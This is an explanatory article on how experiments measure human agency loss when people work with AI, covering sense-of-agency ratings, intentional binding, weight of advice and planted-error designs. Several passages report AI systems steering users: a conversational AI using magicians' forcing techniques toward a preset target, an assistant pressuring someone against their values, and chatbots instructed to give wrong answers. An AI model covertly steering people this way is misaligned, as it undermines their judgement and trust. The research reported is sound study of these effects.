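# Measuring the loss of human agency in experiments with AI

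## What agency loss is and what an experiment can observe

Human agency is a person's capacity to form goals, choose among real options and bring about what they choose. Agency loss is a reduction in that capacity, compared with what the person would have had without an AI system or with a different one. It is a concern because people now hand AI systems decisions they used to make themselves, such as what to read, which account of a quarrel to believe and how to answer a hurt friend. Some researchers study the effects by observing ordinary use, while others build a testbed, a controlled interactive environment in which people work with an AI while software records their choices.

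Anyone designing an experiment on agency loss must first define "agency", and the literature gives little guidance. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers from 32 years of research on how people use computers. Most of those papers never defined agency, and many used the word interchangeably with "autonomy". Some used it to mean the feeling of having caused an outcome, some a person's material influence on a situation, and some whether the outcome fits the person's values. Two experiments can therefore both report findings about agency while measuring different things.

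### Four parts that can fail separately

One remedy is to split agency into parts and measure each one. Four parts are enough for most experiments: feeling in control, judging for oneself, being able to act without help, and having real options and goals of one's own. For example, a hypothetical user named Ruth lets an AI assistant write all her difficult messages, from complaints to her landlord to apologies to her sister. She can lose any one of the four parts while keeping the other three.

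Suppose Ruth tells the assistant exactly what to say, rejects drafts she dislikes and could write the letter herself. She is in control, yet she feels like a bystander. She has lost her sense of agency, the feeling of causing and controlling one's actions and their effects. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) describes earlier research in which high levels of computer assistance lowered people's sense of agency even when the assistance helped them reach their goals. Conversely, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that people can go on feeling in control while their real influence shrinks, because the feeling arises when an outcome matches what they expected or intended, regardless of where the intention came from. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), a study of AI in creative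 work, also distinguishes control from ownership, so Ruth might feel that she steered the letter without feeling that it is hers.

A failure of judgement is harder to notice. Ruth feels in charge, writes well and can send whatever she likes, but she asks the assistant whether her sister behaved badly and adopts its answer. Her judgement has failed if she would have adopted the opposite answer had the assistant given it, regardless of the reasons for either. Taking advice is not a failure in itself, since people who ask a friend usually weigh what they hear.

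A person can lose the ability to act without help while the other aspects of their agency seem intact. Ruth knows what she thinks, feels in control of each message and can choose any reply as long as the assistant is running. But when the service goes down on the evening she must answer her landlord, she cannot write past the first line.

Options are the hardest part of agency to observe. Ruth's employer routes all client messages through the assistant, which offers her three conciliatory drafts. She could easily write a flat refusal, but she has no way to send one. When she wants to give a soft answer anyway, nothing she feels, thinks or does reveals that she couldn't have sent a refusal. Goals can narrow too. Ruth used to try both to keep the peace and to get her deposit back. If a year of soft drafts leaves her trying only to keep the peace, she may do so very skilfully and still have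 lost some agency.

### Loss compared with what

If Ruth writes a poor letter without her AI assistant, that alone is not evidence of loss, because she may always have written poor letters. Claiming a loss means comparing her with a counterfactual Ruth who never had the assistant, and nobody can observe both.

Comparing users with non-users does not isolate an assistant's effect on agency, because people who take up an assistant differ from people who don't. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. Participants with unpredictable, poorly supported lives tended to use chatbots across more sensitive areas of life, and they also reported the largest gains in agency. If a survey found heavy users to be more dependent,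 or more capable, the circumstances that led to their heavy use could explain the difference.

Comparing Ruth with her earlier self has a different weakness, since people change for many reasons in the meantime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two groups both average 60 points out of 100 for letters they write unaided. After a month of practice, the group without an assistant averages 70 and the group with one averages 62. The assistant's users have improved, but without it they would probably have averaged about 8 points more, like the other group.

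Random assignment justifies that "probably". If chance alone decides who gets the assistant, the two groups will resemble each other on average in skill, confidence and every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. The people who go without are the control group, and their average stands in for the missing counterfactual, but only for the assisted group as a whole. The experiment can therefore estimate how much people lose on average, but not how much Ruth lost.

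The control group also determines which effect an experiment estimates. Comparing people who use an AI assistant with people who write alone estimates the effect of having an assistant at all. Comparing them with people who have a human helper estimates the effect of the helper being an AI, and comparing them with people whose assistant asks questions but writes no drafts estimates the effect of the assistant's design. An assistant could do badly in one comparison and well in another.

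### Proxies and effect sizes

Researchers can't measure agency directly, so they use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. Each of the four parts needs its own proxy.

| Part of agency | A possible proxy | What the proxy can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feeling in control | Ruth's rating of how far she caused the message | Whether she did cause it |
| Judging for oneself | How far her verdict moves towards the assistant's | Whether moving was sensible |
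| Acting without help | The quality of a letter she writes once the assistant is gone | Whether she will ever need to write one |
| Real options and goals | The range of replies open to her | Whether any of them is worth sending |

A withdrawal test provides the proxy for acting without help. Researchers take the AI away from people who have been working with it, have them continue, and compare them with people who never had it.

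Proxies are measured in different units, so researchers often convert a result into an effect size, commonly Cohen's d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups (the typical distance of a score from its group's average). In the invented example the averages were 70 and 62, so if the standard deviation within each group is 16 points, d = (70 − 62) / 16 = 0.5. With bell-shaped scores, a randomly chosen person from the control group would then outscore a randomly chosen assistant user about 64 times in 100. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

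With 50 people in each group, an estimated d of 0.5 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, so the true effect could be trivial or large. The value of d also depends on how much scores vary, so the same 8-point difference would give a d of 1.0 if the standard deviation were only 8. And half a standard deviation on a feeling-of-control questionnaire is not the same amount of agency as half a standard deviation in unaided writing, even though both give a d of 0.5.

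### Reliance, deskilling and disempowerment

Agency loss is easy to confuse with reliance, over-reliance and deskilling. Reliance is acting on an AI's output, whether or not that is wise. Ruth relies on her assistant every day, but that alone doesn't show whether she is worse off. Over-reliance is following an AI when it would have been better not to, and the term means little without a stated benchmark for "better". Deskilling is the loss of a skill. It most directly affects the ability to act without help, though people disagree about whether it is a loss worth caring about.

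*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, and two other institutions, defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic to their values, or their actions are misaligned with their values. The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the land is degraded scrub when it holds endangered species. It might instead pressure them into ranking economic need above nature, against their own convictions, without misstating the facts. Or the person might understand the facts and judge by their own values, but run short of time and submit a comment drafted by the assistant that misstates their position.

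Sharma and colleagues explicitly define disempowerment by outcomes in a situation, not by a person's capacities. The person with the misleading forest comment could still have written a true one. They also hold that deskilling need not disempower people. In their view, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is no less empowered. Losing a skill disempowers a person only if the skill was integral to seeing accurately, sensing what matters or acting on it. They distinguish disempowerment from diminished agency, since a person can act very effectively on values that someone else has pressed on them.

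That last claim depends on a narrow use of "agency", close to effectiveness. If agency includes forming goals of one's own, as it does here, the manipulated but effective person has lost some of it. Losing capacity is still different from being situationally disempowered. If Ruth can no longer write a hard letter but her assistant says exactly what she means, she has lost capacity without being situationally disempowered. If she keeps all her skills but sends an apology she doesn't mean, she is disempowered with her capacities intact. Cases like the second occurred among the Claude conversations to which Sharma and colleagues applied their definition, where some users sent messages drafted by the assistant and then regretted it, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". A withdrawal test would not detect this disempowerment, and checking whether messages match the sender's values would not detect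 Ruth's loss of capacity in the first case.

### Agency as the options a person has

An older philosophical tradition starts from what people could do, regardless of what they end up doing. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2005) uses "capability" for a person's opportunity to achieve the things they might value doing or being. When Gandhi fasted in protest against British rule, he was as undernourished as a famine victim, but unlike the victim, he could have eaten. Sen uses a second case to show that freedom involves more than opportunity. Natasha decides to go out for the evening, and an authority then orders her to do so. She does what she would have done anyway, but her freedom is still reduced because she no longer controls the process that leads to the action.

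If software records only the message each participant sends, a free choice and a forced one look the same in the data. To tell them apart, researchers have to record which replies were available and who or what selected among them, or vary the available replies and see whether participants' behaviour changes.

Philip Pettit's *Agency-Freedom and Option-Freedom* (2003) distinguishes views of freedom as non-limitation, which focus on a person's options, from views of freedom as non-domination, which focus on the person's standing as an agent. In the non-domination tradition, a person is usually considered dominated when another party has the power to interfere with their choices at will, even if it never does. Ruth's employer, for example, could let her write refusals for years and still have the power to remove them at any time. Mitelut and colleagues borrow Pettit's terms to define agency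 as the future availability of options and freedoms that lead to well-being, and they also express this definition as a formula. They use the terms more loosely than Pettit does, because they treat non-domination as access to several valuable goals and leave out the power held by others.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires, among other things, enough "variety", the cybernetician Ross Ashby's term for the range of responses available to deal with whatever the environment brings. A heater that can handle a mild winter but not a blizzard lacks variety. So does a powerful heater that someone has set never to run at full strength, which is why the paper separates what a system can do from what it will do. The distinction also applies to people. Ruth may be able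 to refuse a client and still never do it. Taking the assistant away from her tests what she can write, while watching her with the assistant at hand shows what she will write.

On this account, deskilling counts as a loss of agency because it removes responses. A navigator who has forgotten how to steer by the stars has fewer ways to cope when the satellite signal fails. But Chin and colleagues do not treat every delegated skill as a loss of control over what matters. For example, a delivery company that leaves the driving to its drivers still controls its deliveries. Their disagreement with Sharma and colleagues is therefore smaller than it looks, and much of it is about facts: how often the aid fails, what else the person can fall back on, and how much the task matters when the aid fails.

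### When reliance adds to agency

If agency is partly a matter of what a person can do, then even a tool they depend on completely can increase it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) uses the example of a bicycle, which gives mobility to someone who can ride and has roads to ride on, but very little to someone with neither the skill nor the roads. Capability in this sense depends partly on things outside the person. Research on ageing and accessibility, the largest group of papers that Bennett and colleagues reviewed, largely takes this for granted and treats technology as a way to help people live independently and keep up their ties with family. Chin and colleagues add that more variety can also change a person's goals, as new wealth does, by bringing within reach things they would not previously have thought of attempting.

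If Ruth had severe dyslexia and had never been able to write to her landlord, the assistant would let her contest a charge. A test with the assistant present would show a large gain, and a properly controlled withdrawal test would show no loss, because without the assistant she would be no worse off than before. Only a test that compared her unaided letters with her aided ones would make the assistant look harmful. That comparison is misleading because it treats the benefit of an aid as evidence of harm, as if glasses damaged eyesight because people see worse without them.

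The users Beacock and colleagues interviewed mostly described their own reliance in this spirit. They reported gains in getting tasks done, thinking clearly, handling emotions and dealing with other people and, less often, with institutions. One woman in Singapore, who used a chatbot to draft emails and prepare for meetings, credited it with greater respect from male colleagues and higher pay. These are the perceptions of people recruited because they already used chatbots daily. The study, by a Google unit and the consultancy Gemic, had no control group. Beacock and colleagues warn that a perceived gain may not translate into material effects or long-term capacity, and some participants suspected the same. An American who was relieved to have help with data analysis also caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum, and feared that he was "getting dumb". He may have gained in one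 part of agency and lost in another, and only a comparison with similar people who never had the chatbot could show whether he was right.

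## Measuring how much control people feel

Researchers can measure how much control people feel by asking them to rate it. If people with an AI assistant give lower ratings on average than people without one, they have lost some of their sense of agency. Some psychologists distrust such ratings and prefer an indirect measure called intentional binding, in which they infer the feeling from small errors in how people judge time. The two measures often give different results, so an experiment's outcome can depend on which one the researcher chose.

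### Ratings and questionnaires

Most ratings concern a single event. For example, participants may rate how strongly they felt they caused a movement on a screen. General questionnaires, such as the Sense of Agency Scale, measure how much control people feel they have over their mind, body and surroundings. A general questionnaire would suit a study of Ruth's year with her assistant better than a single question, which would suit a study of one letter.

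Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, points out that "Did you do that?" is a strange question when nobody else could have done it, and that it is hard to find a sensible comparison for the answer. People can also answer from what they know about the task, without drawing on any feeling of control. People who have no control also don't reliably choose the bottom of the scale. In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) had people watch a circle on a screen stop growing by itself, and these people rated their control over the outcome at 32 on average, on a scale from 1 to 100. A single rating therefore means little, and researchers have to compare ratings between conditions.

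### One trial of a binding experiment

Haggard and two colleagues introduced intentional binding in 2002. In a typical trial, a participant watches a small clock whose hand goes round once every 2.56 seconds. She presses a key whenever she likes, and 250 milliseconds (ms) later the computer plays a tone. The hand keeps moving for a moment, then stops at a random point. She reports where the hand was when she pressed the key or, in a separate block of trials, when she heard the tone.

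People who caused the tone tend to place the key press slightly too late and the tone slightly too early, as if the two had moved towards each other. But people misread clocks anyway, so the experiment also needs trials in which she presses the key without causing a tone, and trials in which she hears a tone without pressing anything. With invented averages, her results might look like this:

| Event she times | Error when the event occurs alone | Error when her key press causes the tone | Shift |
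| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key press | 5 ms too early | 10 ms too late | 15 ms later |
| Tone | 10 ms too late | 25 ms too early | 35 ms earlier |

Her binding score is 15 + 35 = 50 ms, so she experiences the 250 ms delay as about 200 ms. Researchers interpret a higher score as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

In a quicker version, called interval estimation, participants guess the length of the delay. Someone who guesses 370 ms for a delay of 400 ms scores −30, and a lower score means more binding. This version works with tasks that keep people's eyes busy, but it is less robust and cannot show whether the perceived time of the action or of the outcome has shifted.

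### What happens to the feeling when a computer helps

*I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) used interval estimation to study assisted pointing. The 24 participants chose one of two targets on a screen and moved the mouse to it, and hitting the target set off a beep after a short delay. Software could pull the pointer towards the nearer target, and each person worked with no help, mild help, medium help and high help. At the highest level, the pointer moved to the target even if the person's hand stopped moving.

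Participants guessed the delay about 17 ms too short without help and 16 ms too short with mild help. With medium help they guessed 10 ms too long, and with high help 5 ms too long. Binding dropped once, between mild and medium help, rather than declining gradually as the researchers had expected. They suggested that there may be a "tipping point" beyond which help weakens the sense of agency. People still hit the target they had chosen, because the task was designed so that the computer would almost never mistake it. But their feeling of having done it weakened, if binding measures that feeling.

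The drop of 26 ms is only about a third of the standard deviation between participants, and the overall difference between the four levels barely reached statistical significance. The experiment is reasonable evidence that help can weaken people's feeling of control even while they still control the outcome. It is much weaker evidence that a tipping point exists, and weaker still for where one would lie in another task.

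People's sense of control declined gradually as automation increased in a flight simulator. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, had 13 people with no particular flying expertise steer an aircraft to avoid others. At the lowest level of automation, participants chose a new heading, dialled it in and pressed a button to engage it. At higher levels, automation took over first the choice, then the dialling and finally the button, until participants only watched. With each step, participants judged the delay between command and result to be longer and rated themselves as less of a cause of the manoeuvre.

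Within each person, the two measures correlated at −0.84 on average, which Berberian and colleagues treat as support for binding as a measure of agency. But each correlation uses only four points, one per level of automation, and any two quantities that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly across four levels. The timing effect also disappeared at the shortest delay, 750 ms. The ratings are easier to interpret, since automation took decisions away from these participants and they noticed.

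People who instruct an AI are further removed from the result than people using a mouse. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, published in October 2026, tests this in two online experiments, with 35 and 47 people in the final analyses. In the second, a key press made a synthetic voice say "left" or "right", and a ghost on the screen then moved that way, winning or losing points. Participants chose the direction with an arrow key in some rounds, while in others they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random.

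After adjustment for the length of the delay, the average timing error was −42 ms between the key press and the voice, and +31 ms between the voice and the ghost's movement. People showed binding for the voice, which was the computer's response to their command, but not for the movement that the response caused. Because the adjustment centres the errors near zero across all trials, these figures show that people compressed the first interval more than the second, but not how much they compressed either.

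Choosing the direction had no detectable effect on the timing errors but a large effect on the ratings. Participants mostly said they had caused the movement when they had picked the direction, and mostly said they hadn't when the computer had picked it, even if they won points. The ratings reflected a real difference in control that the timing data didn't show. With the arrow keys people controlled where the ghost went, while with the space bar they controlled only when it moved.

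In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions*, Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025) studied a task much closer to Ruth's. Twelve Japanese participants answered six formal emails in each of three ways: unaided, by prompting an AI to write a draft, and by answering questions that the AI had generated from the incoming email. When answering questions, participants produced text faster, found the work less taxing and were more satisfied than with either alternative. Outside evaluators also rated replies written this way higher than the unaided ones.

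Yet participants felt less authorship of the replies, and less control over their content, than in the other two conditions. On a statistic that runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (everyone ranks the conditions identically), their agreement was 0.95 for authorship and 0.89 for control. The sample is tiny, but the result doesn't come from a few unusual people.

The lower ratings are harder to interpret. Participants who answer questions write less of the email, so a low score for "I wrote this" is partly accurate. They could also add their own answers, ignore the questions and edit the draft. Testing whether they had lost control over the content would require comparing their replies with what they had wanted to say before they saw the questions.

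Other researchers have tried recording brain activity instead of using questions or clocks. In *Whose mind is it anyway?*, Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025) analysed recordings from 27 people playing a risk-taking game in which they turned over cards to win or lose points. In one condition, the experimenters told players that an AI system was monitoring their brains and emitting inaudible sounds to help them choose cards. No such system existed, and the game was rigged. Alpha and low beta brain waves were slightly stronger when players believed they had help, and Villa and colleagues conclude that this belief reduced players' sense of agency.

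That conclusion goes well beyond the data. The analysis includes no ratings of how much control the players felt. Alpha waves also vary with attention and memory. Turning over a winning card instead of a losing one changed them about ten times as much as the supposed AI did. Villa and colleagues also cite earlier work that links a stronger sense of agency to stronger alpha and beta waves, which would reverse their conclusion. The experiment shows that believing in an AI aid can change brain activity, but it leaves open whether that belief changes how much control people feel.

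### Does binding reflect intention?

The name "intentional binding" implies that the effect depends on a person's intention, but critics dispute this. Le and colleagues describe some experiments that found binding between causes and effects when nobody had acted intentionally, and one that found similar binding for voluntary and involuntary movements. On the critics' view, binding reflects a belief that one event caused another. Ruth would then show binding for any tone she believed her key press had caused, whether or not she had wanted to hear it.

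Haggard replies that in the original experiments the compression was absent when the tone followed a passive movement, one the participant had not initiated. Strictly speaking, intentional binding is the difference in compression between voluntary and passive movements. The largest body of evidence partly supports him. *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), a meta-analysis of 75 studies, found that the timing of both actions and outcomes shifted more when the action was more voluntary. But the shift in outcomes also depended on the length of the delay, whether the outcome was pleasant, and which sense people perceived it with.

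Intention is probably one of several things that contribute to binding. An experiment can isolate the effect of intention by varying only whether a movement is voluntary. Experiments with AI assistants can rarely do this, because an assistant usually changes the speed and predictability of the outcome as well as the user's part in it.

If binding and ratings measured the same feeling, people who scored high on one should tend to score high on the other. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* reports no correlation between binding and scores on the Sense of Agency Scale, either in patients or in the comparison group. *Sense of Agency and User Experience* (Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues, 2022) lists several earlier studies that also found no correlation.

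Their own experiments suggest that ratings also reflect things other than the feeling of control. Tapping one's own skin to control a computer produced more binding than pressing a button or tapping a touchpad. In a game with the same three devices, people reported more control with skin than with the touchpad, but not more than with the button. They also performed best with the button, so they may have rated their control partly by how well the device worked.

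Le and colleagues found that the two measures moved in opposite directions. In their first experiment, 123 people had to stop a growing circle before it turned red and cost them the most points. They worked either alone or with "Bobby", an artificial partner that had a smiling face and could also stop the circle. Bobby was a simple program set to step in on 30 per cent of trials. Participants rated their control and reproduced the delay between a tone and the circle's change of colour. The researchers analysed only the trials in which the participant had stopped the circle.

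With Bobby, the average rating fell from 69 to 63 out of 100. But the reproduced delay also fell, from 98 to 91 per cent of its true length, which means more binding. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with 102 people, where ratings fell from 72 to 62 and reproduced delays from 89 to 84 per cent. A researcher who used only one of these measures would have reported a loss of agency from the ratings or a gain from the binding.

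Le and colleagues suggest that ratings reflect how people consciously assign responsibility, while binding reflects how strongly the mind links an action to its effect. The results fit this explanation, though the evidence for increased binding is modest. When Bobby could only watch, ratings stayed close to those of people working alone. Binding was between the levels in the other two conditions and did not differ reliably from either.

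Binding has also been inconsistent with other artificial partners. *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions* reports that a timing measure of agency fell sharply when 28 people worked with a plain motor. In *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, people showed no binding with a computer partner, even when they knew that they had caused the tone themselves. Ratings have been more consistent. *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, a thesis, found that people reported less control with any partner, whether they believed it was a human, a robot or a program. Binding is therefore a poor choice as the main measure of felt control in experiments on AI.

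### Feeling in control without being so

People can feel in control when they are not, so even a perfect measure of the feeling would not measure control. Stage magicians, for example, use "forcing" to offer a spectator a choice while steering them towards a particular card. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes three ways to do this. A magician can place a card where the spectator is most likely to reach for it. A magician can let the spectator cut the deck anywhere when the cut doesn't affect which card appears. A magician can also let the spectator pick an item, and decide afterwards whether picking it meant keeping it or discarding it. In the experiments Toida reviews, people often reported feeling free or in control in such situations.

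Binding would not reveal this kind of steering, because it concerns the link between an action and its effect, and a magician who places a card where the spectator is likely to pick it intervenes before the spectator acts. Toida proposes the term "authorship binding" for the link between a choice and the person who experiences it as their own, but nobody has yet developed a separate measure for it.

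Toida also cites a 2026 experiment in which an AI used forcing techniques in conversation to steer people towards a target set in advance. It narrowed their options with questions and reframed what they said, yet they still reported relatively high agency. Suppose Ruth's assistant asks whether she would like to apologise to her sister briefly or at length. She picks "briefly" and feels the decision was hers, though the question left out the option of not apologising. By contrast, participants in the email study reported less control even though they could reject any question.

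In the standard account of how the feeling of control arises, the brain predicts the result of an action and compares the prediction with sensory feedback. Mitelut and colleagues point out that a match can produce the feeling wherever the goal came from. People also infer agency after the fact. Toida describes earlier research in which people were more likely to believe they had caused an event if they had thought of it beforehand, the thought matched what happened, and no other cause stood out. An AI assistant that suggests a reply and then stays in the background can meet all three conditions.

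Not all steering is a loss of agency, however. Any list of options must have some order, and a spectator who compares two cards and takes the nearer one has still made a choice. Toida also expects the feeling of authorship to break down when the influence is strong enough or people recognise it. Forcing shows that people can rate their control highly while being heavily influenced, but not how often everyday assistants influence people that heavily.

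### What ratings remain good for

Ratings are still the most direct evidence of how people experience working with an AI. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* describes a proposal that a lost sense of agency is one reason operators fail to retake control when automation breaks down. If so, a low rating could be an early warning even while the system works well. Researchers would need to test this proposal by making the automation fail and checking whether people who had felt less control respond worse.

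Ratings are also more practical than binding, which requires a single, well-defined action and a short delay. Bergström and colleagues write that the clock method regularly takes over 20 minutes per condition and that researchers can't build it into a task such as typing. The method would be hard to apply to someone who spends half an hour discussing a family quarrel with a chatbot.

More specific questions would make ratings more informative, because a single question about "control" combines answers to different questions into one number. Toida notes that "I decided", "I could have chosen something else" and "I was not guided" are different claims, and a person can sincerely make the first while the third is false. Ruth might say that she decided to send the apology and could have sent a refusal, but that the assistant gave her the idea to apologize.

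The most useful design varies how much control people actually have and checks whether their ratings of it change too. Suppose an assistant carries out one group's choices in nine rounds out of ten and another group's in five. If the groups rate their control at 70 and 45 out of 100, people can tell the difference, and their ratings are useful evidence about that kind of control. If both groups answer 70, the assistant can override people's choices without making them feel less in control, and researchers would need to record what people chose and what the assistant did to detect the loss.

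## Measuring how far people follow AI advice

People often fail to notice when someone steers their choices, so researchers also measure how advice changes the choices themselves. They compare people's answers before and after an AI gives advice, or compare people who get advice with people who don't. Both comparisons can show how far people follow an AI. Whether people follow it too far is a separate question, because following a good adviser is usually sensible.

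### First answer, advice, final answer

The standard protocol comes from research on human advisers. In each round, a participant answers a question alone, sees the advice, and then keeps or changes that answer. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) explains that when the final answer matches the AI's, researchers need the first answer to tell whether the AI changed the participant's mind or merely agreed with it. For example, if Ruth already believed that her landlord must return her deposit before her assistant told her so, the assistant did not change her mind.

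When answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between them:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose Ruth thinks £40 is a fair deduction for a scratched door. Her assistant suggests £60, and she settles on £55. Her weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 15 / 20 = 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, 0.5 that she chose the midpoint, and 1 that she adopted the assistant's figure.

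*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites earlier research finding that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's answer. Averaging their own answer with the adviser's would usually be more accurate, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. For example, if the fair deduction is £50, Ruth and her assistant are each wrong by £10 in opposite directions, so their average is right.

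The weight of advice is undefined when the advice equals the first answer, and it is erratic when the two are close, since moving by £1 towards advice that is £1 away counts as complete adoption. An average can also hide different behaviour. Everyone in a group averaging 0.5 might have moved halfway to the AI's answer, or half might have copied it and half ignored it. The measure also doesn't show whether moving was wise. If the fair deduction was £40, Ruth's move made her answer worse.

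### Accepting good advice and resisting bad advice

When a question has a correct answer, researchers can count good and bad changes of mind separately. Schemmer and colleagues propose two rates. "Relative AI reliance" is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. "Relative self-reliance" is how often people keep their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

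Suppose a group of participants disagree with an AI on 60 questions. The AI is right on 40 of them, and the participants switch to its answer on 30 of those, so their relative AI reliance is 30 / 40 = 0.75. The participants are right on the other 20 and keep their own answer on 8, so their relative self-reliance is 8 / 20 = 0.40. Neither rate counts questions on which the participants and the AI agreed from the start, because those don't show whether the AI influenced the participants.

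Schemmer and colleagues tested this on 200 people, each of whom judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers picked the reviews so that the AI was right about exactly half. Participants switched to correct advice in 29.6 per cent of cases and resisted wrong advice in 71.9 per cent. A second group also saw which words had most influenced the AI's verdict. They switched to correct advice more often, in 38.9 per cent of cases, and resisted wrong advice about as often, in 69.5 per cent.

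These participants resisted wrong advice in 71.9 per cent of cases, so they switched to it in 28.1 per cent, almost exactly as often as they switched to correct advice. They were reluctant to switch but did not distinguish correct advice from wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9 per cent as a sign that they could. The group that saw the influential words did slightly better, switching in 38.9 per cent of cases when the AI was right and 30.5 per cent when it was wrong. A high rate of resisting wrong advice can come from stubbornness, and a high rate of accepting correct advice can come from gullibility.

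The rates also vary widely between tasks. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help were misled in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had been right, and missed 3.9 per cent of their chances to correct a mistake. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice about 40 per cent of the time. A rate from one experiment therefore applies to the group, AI and task studied, and does not measure people's general tendency to defer. Researchers also disagree on how to score reliance. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) identifies three main approaches and finds limited research on whether they are valid across domains.

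None of this works for Ruth's question about whether her sister behaved badly. As *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out, personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. Researchers can still measure influence by randomly assigning the advice people get. If an assistant blames the sister in half the conversations and defends her in the other half, the difference between the two groups' verdicts shows how far the assistant shifted their judgments, but not whether the change lasts.

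### Planted errors

When an AI is usually right, people who check every answer and people who check none will both agree with it. To tell them apart, researchers make the AI give wrong answers to some questions. *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*, a summary from the University of California, Merced, describes experiments with simulated drone strikes in which a robot gave unreliable advice. Participants' first choices were right about 70 per cent of the time, but their final choices only about 50 per cent.

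Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, planted errors in a chatbot. They ran three preregistered experiments, with hypotheses recorded in advance, involving 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. Participants solved seven problems that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

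In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one to each problem, at random, with a short explanation. People with the assistant solved 71.0 per cent of the problems when its answer was correct and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 45.8 per cent for people working alone. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, against 65 for people working alone, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

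Shaw and Nave report an effect size of 0.81, using a version of Cohen's measure for percentages. This figure compares correct AI with faulty AI, so it combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. The harm alone, measured by comparing faulty AI with no AI, is about 0.3 on the same scale.

Press accounts give two figures for how often people followed the AI's wrong answers, both from the paper. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* gives 80 per cent, rounded from the first experiment's 79.8 per cent. Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* gives 73.2 per cent, the figure across all three experiments. Orland also writes that people overruled the AI 19.7 per cent of the time, but that counts only the times they then answered correctly. They overruled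 it and still got the problem wrong another 7.1 per cent of the time.

Both percentages cover only the trials on which people opened the chat. In the first experiment, they opened it on 52.8 per cent of the trials with a planted error, so they took a wrong answer from the assistant on about 42 per cent of all the trials with a planted error.

Even that figure overstates the assistant's influence. The planted error was the mistake people tend to make anyway, and Shaw and Nave did not ask for a first answer, so some participants who "followed" the AI would have been wrong without it. The comparison with people working alone avoids this problem. Faulty AI lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all trials. Assuming it had no effect when people left the chat closed, accuracy fell by about 27 points when they opened it. The faulty advice would therefore have caused about 27 wrong answers in every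 100 such trials, far fewer than the 80 that matched it.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per problem. Time pressure cut accuracy on unaided problems from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Among people who used the assistant at least twice, those under time pressure solved 71.3 per cent of the problems when the assistant's advice was right and 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. But time pressure did not reliably change how well people distinguished good advice from bad.

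In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They overrode 42.3 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent among participants without incentives or feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92.2 against 87.6 per cent), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. The experiment can't show whether the incentives or the feedback caused the improvement, because the same people received both.

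Even with incentives and feedback, people were still less accurate with faulty AI than when working alone. Incentives and feedback raised accuracy on problems with planted errors from 30.7 to 45.5 per cent, but raised accuracy on unaided problems more, from 42.4 to 64.2 per cent. The gap therefore widened from about 12 to 19 percentage points. Each person worked on only one problem unaided, so these estimates are too imprecise to show that the harm grew, but there is no sign that it shrank.

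Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with "cognitive offloading", in which people use the AI to aid their own reasoning. But they infer these mental processes from the answers alone, so a person who follows a wrong answer counts as having surrendered even if they checked it carefully and made a mistake.

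### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

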